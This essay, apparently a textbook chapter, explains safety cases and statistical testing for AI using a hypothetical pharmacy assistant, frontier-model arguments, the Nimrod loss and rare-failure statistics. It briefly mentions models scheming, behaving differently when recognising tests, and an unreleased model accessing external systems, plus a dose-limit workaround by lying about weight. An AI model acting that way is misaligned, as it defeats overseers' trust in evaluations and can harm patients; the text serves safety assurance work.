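Suppose the benchmark, red-teaming and interpretability results for the hypothetical pharmacy's assistant are all good. The model answers 96% of real patients' questions correctly, the supplier has fixed every failure the red team found, and the model seems to use the child's weight. These results still don't settle whether the chief pharmacist should offer the assistant to patients, because that also depends on how much harm the pharmacy is prepared to risk.

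Safety engineers would tell the chief pharmacist that someone has to write down the claim, the setting, the hazards and the acceptable level of risk, and then use the evidence to argue for the claim. This document is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that it must be an argument about outcomes. A developer must therefore explain why the tests it ran and the standards it followed are enough, not just list them. The burden of proof is on the developer because reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

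In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits, even taken together, can't give assurance about how an AI system will perform in different fields or for different groups of users. They point out that in medicine, researchers continue to gather evidence after approval. For example, reports of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines helped reveal a risk of heart inflammation, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. What counts as safe also changes. In Europe, a "crashworthy" car once had to protect only its occupants, but regulators later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists.

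### From reactors to chatbots

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). To write a safety case, a company has to work out what might go wrong with its own system. Assurance in energy and transport had traditionally meant following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without working out what else might go wrong.

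British regulations from 1992 require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways often have to approve a safety case before they license a facility. Aerospace companies, armed forces and carmakers also adopted safety cases. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one written in the same standard notation. Developers of self-driving cars often use safety cases to argue that their cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

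Interest in safety cases for frontier models, the most capable AI models, grew in 2024. Most later work builds on two papers, *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) and one by Buhl and colleagues. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

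Safety cases are attractive for AI because they are flexible. Buhl and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, that any rules would soon be out of date, and that developers know more about their models than regulators do. It therefore makes sense to let developers choose their methods and require them to justify the choice. The disadvantage is that a regulator has to judge each case individually, which is expensive and may let weak cases pass. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

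### The parts of a safety case

| Term | Meaning | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the author wants others to accept | Dangerous doses rarely reach patients |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects a claim to narrower claims or to evidence | Software blocks most dangerous doses, and a pharmacist catches some of the rest |
| Evidence | Observable facts that support a claim | The software's results on 500 known overdoses |
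| Context | The system and setting for which the claim holds | This version of the model, with the software running and a pharmacist on duty |
| Assumption | Something the argument needs but the author doesn't try to prove | Next month's questions will resemble this month's |
| Defeater | A reason why the evidence might not support the claim | The pharmacist approves flagged answers without reading them |

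Feakins and colleagues take their definitions from an international standard. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong dose in the assistant's answer. A *hazardous event* is one that can cause harm, such as a parent giving a child that dose. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers try to eliminate each hazard, then to make harm less likely or less severe. Someone with the authority must then accept the remaining risk. In Britain, that person is expected to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

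People usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Claims-Arguments-Evidence*, or CAE, has the three kinds of element in its name. Two kinds of argument do most of the work:

- In *decomposition*, the author splits a claim into parts. To argue that the assistant is safe, the pharmacy could argue that each hazard poses an acceptable risk. This also requires a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.
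- In *substitution*, the author replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. To argue that the assistant rarely errs with patients, the pharmacy could argue that it rarely errs on a test. The side-claim here is that the test is representative, so a doubt about construct validity is a doubt about this step.

*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) has six kinds of element. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* is a way of breaking a goal down, and a *solution* is evidence. The other three are *context*, *assumption* and *justification*, the last of which gives the reason for a choice. One type of arrow links a goal to what supports it, and another links it to the context in which it holds. CAE is easier to read, but GSN makes it harder to leave the context vague.

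### A safety case for the pharmacy assistant

The top claim needs a standard of acceptable risk, and the pharmacy could borrow the comparison with people from self-driving cars:

*With the current model, the dose-checking software and a pharmacist on duty, no more dangerous doses reach patients than when staff answer the same questions by telephone.*

Suppose past records show that staff give a dangerous dose in 1 of every 100,000 answers. At 20,000 questions a day, that is one every five days.

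| | An ordinary question gets a dangerous answer | Someone tricks the assistant into approving a dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Software blocks doses above the national formulary's limit, and the pharmacist corrects flagged answers | The same software applies its limits however a message is worded |
| Evidence needed | Error rates on a random sample of real messages, tests of the software, and a trial of the pharmacist's checking | A review of the software's code, and attacks by a red team that knows how it works |
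| Defeater | The pharmacist stops checking properly | The person lies about the facts that the software uses |

For ordinary questions, the argument is partly arithmetic. The assistant gives 800 wrong answers a day, and suppose a pharmacist who reads a sample of them judges 1 in 40 to be dangerous, which makes 20 a day. The software blocks 90% of these and leaves 2. The assistant flags half of the remainder, and the pharmacist corrects 90% of the flagged ones, so the number that reach patients each day is

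2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 1.1

This is more than five times the limit, so the chief pharmacist can't sign. But the calculation also shows where to improve the system. Suppose most of the dangerous answers that get through concern children whose weight the parent left out, so the software had no dose limit to apply. The pharmacy then instructs the assistant to always ask for the weight. If the software now blocks 99% of dangerous answers, 0.2 a day remain before the pharmacist's check and 0.11 after it, or about one every nine days. That leaves some room under the limit for harm from deliberate tricks.

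All of that margin comes from the pharmacist's check. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review can become a formality when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge a machine. They also suggest that people come to rely too much on a system after many satisfactory answers, because severe failures are too rare to correct the habit. The paper is a perspective with no new data, but the pharmacy can easily test its own review by slipping known errors into the queue on a busy afternoon and counting how many the pharmacist catches. The margin disappears if the pharmacist has started approving everything, because 0.2 dangerous answers a day then reach patients.

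A person who wants more of an opioid than the doctor prescribed could get around the software's limit by exaggerating their weight or leaving out yesterday's dose, because the software would calculate the limit from wrong or incomplete information. A red team that tried only strange prompts would miss this. The pharmacy could make the assistant refer all opioid questions to staff. The assistant would then be less useful, but the pharmacy would have a safety claim it could defend.

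### Arguing that a frontier model is safe

The pharmacy can describe its setting fairly precisely, but a company that releases a general-purpose model to millions of people can't foresee every use. Work on frontier safety cases has therefore concentrated on catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed "deployment window" is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues limit the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year.

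Clymer and colleagues divide the possible arguments into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- *Inability*: the robber is an infant. The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control*: the robber is in jail. The model could cause harm if it were unrestricted, but the developer's safeguards prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the robber doesn't steal. The model could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended.
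- *Deference*: the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe. Other AI systems, which have earned people's trust, judge that the model is safe.

They expect developers to rely on these roughly in this order as models become more powerful. Buhl and colleagues adopt the same four and add that a developer can compare a model with an existing system or show that it meets accepted guidelines.

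An inability argument is the easiest to make. A red team works out how someone could use an unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe. It then devises safe *proxy tasks* that any model capable of helping to cause the catastrophe could also do. For example, evaluators can test whether a model could help build a biological weapon by asking it questions about the steps. The developer then has to show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after being trained on them, that it will keep failing throughout the deployment window, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who might misuse the model.

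Since no red team will think of everything, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If a model can't do even a much easier version of a dangerous task, a modest improvement after release is unlikely to make it dangerous. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year's progress in prompting and in the software around the model, plus extra training with a tenth of the original computing power. If improvements went beyond that, the developer would need a new safety case.

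### The template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, sets out an inability argument in detail. The template is for developers who want to claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It is written in CAE, and at each step the developer has to support a narrower claim.

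| Step | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither familiar nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | For novel attacks, monitoring and plans for revising the case or withdrawing the model | Harm comes too fast, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| Risk models | The developer has found the easiest routes to serious harm | Threat research and outside review | Some methods of attack are secret |
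| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks can't give dangerous help | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert opinion | Evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly |
| Test arrangements | The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert advice | An attacker builds an automated agent that nobody tested |
| Results | The model scored below the threshold while doing its best | Scores, training on the tasks, and independent review | An attacker has better training data than the evaluators |

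A risk model specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the AI model helps someone without technical expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. The developer must show that the AI model doesn't raise the non-expert's ability to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

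Suppose apprentices working alone solve 40% of the challenges and non-experts 10%. If non-experts solve 25% with the model's help, the claim holds, even though the model has more than doubled their success rate. Whether that much help is acceptable is a judgement about risk, and the template makes the developer state the threshold so that readers can see that judgement. Goemans and colleagues express the overall risk limit in words because they think a number would suggest more precision than current methods can deliver.

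They start from the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if models and people find the same tasks difficult, but a model could be poor at a beginner's task and good at an expert's.

Another weakness is that the template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the five claims in the table, and the claims were independent, it could be only about 77% sure that all five were true. They also say the central difficulty is completeness, since nobody knows how many risk models or test arrangements are enough.

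Inability arguments also stop working as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate tests for dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect them to fail for very capable systems. A model that could do half of all office work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. This has begun to happen with cyber risk. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was tightening its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. A developer can't use the template to argue that such a model lacks dangerous abilities.

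*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why developers will eventually need arguments from trustworthiness. Inability arguments depend on the model's abilities staying below a threshold, and control arguments depend on a red team that can match whatever the model might try. Both conditions become hard to defend when models are as capable as experts. The developer would then have to show that harmful behaviour is inconsistent with the model's goals, its training or some other basic property. Buhl and colleagues concede that there are no well-established methods for this. They think it may require evidence from inside the model, since a capable system could change its behaviour to pass a test.

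### Starting too late

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but not enough of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly described a document that a developer writes shortly before release, with some monitoring afterwards. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which an airline can trust because the designers made choices throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as firing birds into an engine, are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

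They raise several narrower objections:

- Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A flaw in a model's goals may cause lesser harm long before that, and it isn't clear who decides when it becomes a hazard. The pharmacy's overdoses would fall outside this definition altogether.
- In the cyber template, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.
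- Clymer and colleagues suggest turning safety cases into fixed standards where possible, although the point of a safety case is to fit its setting.
- None of the work on frontier safety cases that they list had gone through formal peer review.

The missing argument about novel attacks matters because writing it out would reveal a gap. The evidence consists of plans to monitor for such attacks, revise the case and take the model offline quickly. These plans might limit the damage from a novel attack, but they do little to show that the first such attack is unlikely or mild. Goemans and colleagues list slow responses as a defeater but leave the remedy to whoever writes a full case.

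The objection to fixed standards is less convincing. Carmakers write safety cases and also follow a detailed international standard, and Feakins and colleagues themselves would like equivalent standards for frontier AI.

The criticism that this work starts too late is partly fair. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers sketch the argument during design, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and track after release whether its claims still hold. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case and revoke approval if it fails. Feakins and colleagues accept that some of this advice exists but find it too brief, and it is brief compared with the guidance on testing a finished model. The pharmacy's experience supports them, because its calculation led to a change in the assistant's instructions, and such a change is much easier to make before launch than after patients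 have got used to the product.

Evidence from earlier stages is harder to specify. Nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's answers to strange questions, in the way that an engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave. Feakins and colleagues sketch what a developer could do about a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer could remove some of the relevant training data, train the model to refuse, train it further to reason about safety rules, and have someone formally accept the remaining risk.

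They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which tests of trained models showed that a training method reduced the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. A case covering a model's whole life would record why developers made each choice and might catch hazards earlier. For now, though, the evidence that those choices worked would still come largely from tests.

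### Arguing for a conclusion

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection, that writing a safety case is bad for people's reasoning because it has researchers argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He thinks a company very likely wouldn't stop if it couldn't make a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a bad one.

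He would rather companies publish a risk report that collects the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks the company can't rule out. Outside experts with no financial stake would review the report and comment on anything the company removed before publication.

Greenblatt also gives a good argument against his own proposal. Evidence about powerful AI will probably be sparse, and companies may avoid looking for facts that make them look bad. When evidence is lacking, a developer can proceed if critics have to demonstrate a risk, but shouldn't if it has to demonstrate safety. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he doubts that "they couldn't show it was safe" would persuade anyone to take strong action. He also expects employees to look harder for signs of danger if their task is to report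 on risk.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a safety case done badly. They say a good one records the hazards that people found throughout development and what they did about each one. This is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure that worries him.

Clymer and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, in which a separate team of experts writes a *risk case* against the system. A regulator would read both the safety case and the risk case, much as a court hears two sides. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that using the two together would fail.

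Risk reports can have gaps too. Anthropic has published a 104-page report organised by type of catastrophe. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says some risks are conspicuously missing and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered". The positions are closer than they first appear, since Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report as long as the report also criticised it. Safety cases and risk reports both need a reader whose job is to find what they leave out.

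### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an official inquiry, found that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

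The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated its safety case as paperwork. The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the military's use of safety cases more generally had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

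Critics can reasonably use the Nimrod to show that money, years of work and an independent adviser don't guarantee a sound safety case. But Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He blamed the people and the process for wasting the best chance to save the aircraft.

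An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If its last five models caused no catastrophe, its staff may assume that the sixth is safe and write the safety case to match, even though the sixth can do things the others couldn't. The pharmacy could make it too after a year without a serious complaint. One precaution would be to pay an outside pharmacist for each hazard they find that isn't in the safety case.

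## Can passing tests rule out a rare failure?

Thirty years of successful flying didn't show that the Nimrod was safe, because passing a test is less conclusive than failing one. If the pharmacy assistant recommends a lethal dose, and does so again when a tester repeats the message, we know it can fail this way. Even after it answers 500 questions, or 5 million, without doing so, it could still recommend a lethal dose on the next. No finite number of passes proves that a failure can't happen, since people can type far more messages than anyone could test.

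Passed tests do support the weaker claim that the failure happens less often than some rate. That rate is easy to calculate and, for common failures, often low enough to be useful.

### What 500 clean answers support

The better of the manager's two models got 20 of 500 questions wrong. Suppose a pharmacist reads all 500 answers and finds none of them dangerous. Let p be the share of answers that would be dangerous in the long run. The chance that one answer is safe is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with one, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

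(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 500, this is about 0.6%. At 20,000 questions a day, the pharmacy can rule out with 95% confidence a rate above about 120 dangerous answers a day, but it can't rule out a rate of 100.

The true number may be much lower than 120. In its safety case, the pharmacy assumed 20 dangerous answers a day before any checks, or 0.1% of answers. A model with that rate would answer 500 questions without a dangerous answer 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰), so a clean result gives the chief pharmacist little reason to think the model is better than that.

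The safety case allows one dangerous answer in 100,000 to reach patients. To support that limit by testing alone, the pharmacy would need about 300,000 answers from the whole system with no dangerous ones among them. At a minute per answer, a pharmacist would spend 5,000 hours reading them. If a single dangerous answer turned up, the pharmacy would need about 474,000 answers in total.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Test questions often come in families, such as ten rewordings of one question about ibuprofen, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the rest safely too. A standard correction divides the number of questions by

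1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 500 questions are worth about 263 and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%. (This is an approximation, because the correction was designed for estimating averages.) Whether the questions resemble those that patients ask is a separate problem, and no number of extra questions will solve it if they don't.

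Evaluators also need to state what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad, so readers can't calculate the share of bad responses, which is the rate users would care about.

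### How far a clean result should change our beliefs

Kaur's July 2026 preprint uses likelihood ratios to calculate how much more confident the chief pharmacist should be after a clean test than before it, which an upper limit doesn't show. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, is the only author, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed, but readers can check the main results with a calculator.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model does harm. In the main example, an unsafe model does harm in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in half as many, 0.5%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the unsafe model divided by the chance of getting it from the acceptable one:

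Λ = ((1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005))ⁿ

After 138 clean trials, Λ is about 0.5, so the odds that the model is unsafe are half what they were before the test. After 458 clean trials, they are a tenth of what they were.

Kaur also gives a figure of 299 trials, based on a different standard. It is the smallest number that gives a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. The pharmacy's upper limit came from the same rule, which doesn't account for how often an acceptable model would pass. A model that does harm in 0.5% of trials would pass all 299 only about 22% of the time, so a clean result divides the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 4.5.

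The number of clean trials needed rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer:

| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep an unsafe model's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

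Which row applies depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should approve the model only if the odds fall to 1 in 100, which is the last row.

Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet the first three standards at a harm rate of 1%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to halve the odds at a rate of 0.1% but far too few for rarer harms.

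Showing that one model is safer than another takes more trials. An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites' chances of detecting that drop would range from 15% to 59%.

Kaur then asks what happens when evaluators can afford only a certain number of trials. With 100,000, they can halve the odds only if the harm rate in question is above about 1.4 in 100,000:

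p = ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000014

Below that rate, even 100,000 clean results don't meet the weakest standard in the table. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures. Kaur argues that if one is, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and look for other evidence.

The number of trials a tester can run varies, though. The pharmacy's limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000 falls just below Kaur's boundary, yet its patients ask 138,629 questions in a week. Most of the work is in checking the answers. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would leave a pharmacist only about 139 to read. The pharmacy would still need to know how often the judge misses a dangerous dose, and it might miss the strange ones that the test is meant to find.

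### When one failure is good news

Suppose a model does harm once in 520 trials. This proves that it can do harm, but it may also be evidence that it is the safer of Kaur's two models. A model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times on average, and exactly once only 2.8% of the time. A model with a 0.5% harm rate would fail between two and three times on average, and exactly once 19.3% of the time. A single failure is therefore nearly seven times as likely from the safer model.

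If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, both models would usually get through 520 trials with at most one failure. A single failure is then about 1.5 times as probable from the more harmful model, while a clean result is only about 1.3 times as probable from the less harmful one. If the less harmful model fails half as often as the other, a single failure is evidence for the more harmful model when that model's rate is below about 0.27%, and for the less harmful model when it is above.

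These figures concern how often a model fails, so a chief pharmacist should use them to work out how many bad doses to expect. To decide whether anyone could ever obtain a lethal dose, the pharmacist should use the "1/ε" rule from the discussion of red-teaming, which concerns whether the model can fail at all. For that decision, a reproduced failure outweighs any number of clean trials.

### When a failed attack is evidence

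Red teams can sometimes get more evidence from a few attempts than a benchmark can from thousands of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 and divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that matching this with ordinary prompts and a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 clean results.

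A second campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems, but it succeeds against 85% of safe ones. This could happen at the pharmacy if the team counted any careless answer as a success. A failed attack by this campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds. Five failed attacks in a row would divide the odds that the system is unsafe by 7.6, which is less than the first campaign achieved with one.

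All these rates are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate the first, evaluators need a *positive control*, a system they know is unsafe. The pharmacy could ask its supplier to plant a dosing fault in a copy of the assistant, then see how often red teams find it without being told it is there. If the real assistant behaved differently when it recognised a test, the result would make a failed attack seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is. The rate against safe systems is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a system is safe. According to Kaur, developers often build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their attacks on these models succeed.

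Evaluators can also easily count too many trials. If an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, the messages aren't independent and together count as one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start by someone who hasn't seen the first.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. Civil aviation commonly requires that equipment cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

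In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

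They then examined two possible ways around this. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

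The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers find the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. At lower failure rates, a test probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

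The pharmacy's safety case has a similar weakness. It assumes that the pharmacist corrects 90% of flagged errors, including those the dose-checking software missed. A missing weight that makes an error hard for the software to catch may also make the error hard for the pharmacist to catch. At a 50% correction rate, 0.15 dangerous answers a day would reach patients instead of 0.11. The pharmacy should therefore test its pharmacist on errors that got past the software.

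Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question through degrees of belief. They considered an observer with no prior view of a program's reliability who watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. If its failure rate is constant, the chance that it will last a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀ this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Likewise, after 500 safe answers, the pharmacy has an even chance that the next 500 will be safe. At 20,000 answers a day, those 500 take 36 minutes. An observer can be far more confident than this only if they were already confident before the test. For example, to conclude after 1,000 hours that a program will probably last a million, they would essentially have to believe it beforehand.

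A developer's track record provides little of that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini apply a similar calculation to a method that has worked n times out of n. If nothing else is known about the method's reliability, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last five models caused no catastrophe could therefore claim a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the next one won't either, and only if it resembles the earlier ones.

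They also found that debugging brings diminishing returns. The most frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them makes less difference. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so earlier clean results don't fully apply to the repaired program. This is a serious problem for AI developers who fix failures by retraining.

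*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it were the same as for human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher.

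Language models have an advantage here, because testers can run many copies at once without risk to anyone. Even Butler and Finelli accepted that brute-force testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, their 1.14 million years of testing falls to 1.32 years. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt would then be whether the simulation is faithful and the program that marks the answers is correct. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

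### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far count each answer only as safe or dangerous. But two messages that both got a safe answer may differ greatly in how likely they were to get a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each message's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular bad behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of messages to predict the highest in a much larger one.

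The method relies on a regularity that extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, predicts under fairly general conditions. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds. For large n,

−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ a straight line when plotted against log n

Suppose the pharmacy finds that one message in 10 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of a dangerous answer, and one in 100 has at least a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold step:

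| Messages at least this risky | Chance of a dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2% | Forecast |

If the same curve held for all messages, a test of 500 questions with one answer each would find no dangerous answers about 96% of the time. Yet at 20,000 questions a day, the pharmacy should expect one or two dangerous answers daily. The chief pharmacist would learn of this risk from the forecast, even though nobody had seen a dangerous answer in the ordinary test.

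Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in a sample. In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give the developer false confidence.

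For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating it. This let them check the forecasts, but a real attacker would accept many other sentences. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts. In every case, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the sample and came from the same source. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested that or studied attackers who adapt to the model. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too, since the line may bend beyond the range that was tested.

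### Making rare answers common

To use this method, the pharmacy would have to measure chances as low as one in 10,000. Doing that by simple repetition takes tens of thousands of answers per message. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why single answers aren't enough. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks, to five small open models. They then compared one answer per request, generated by taking the model's most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

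| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

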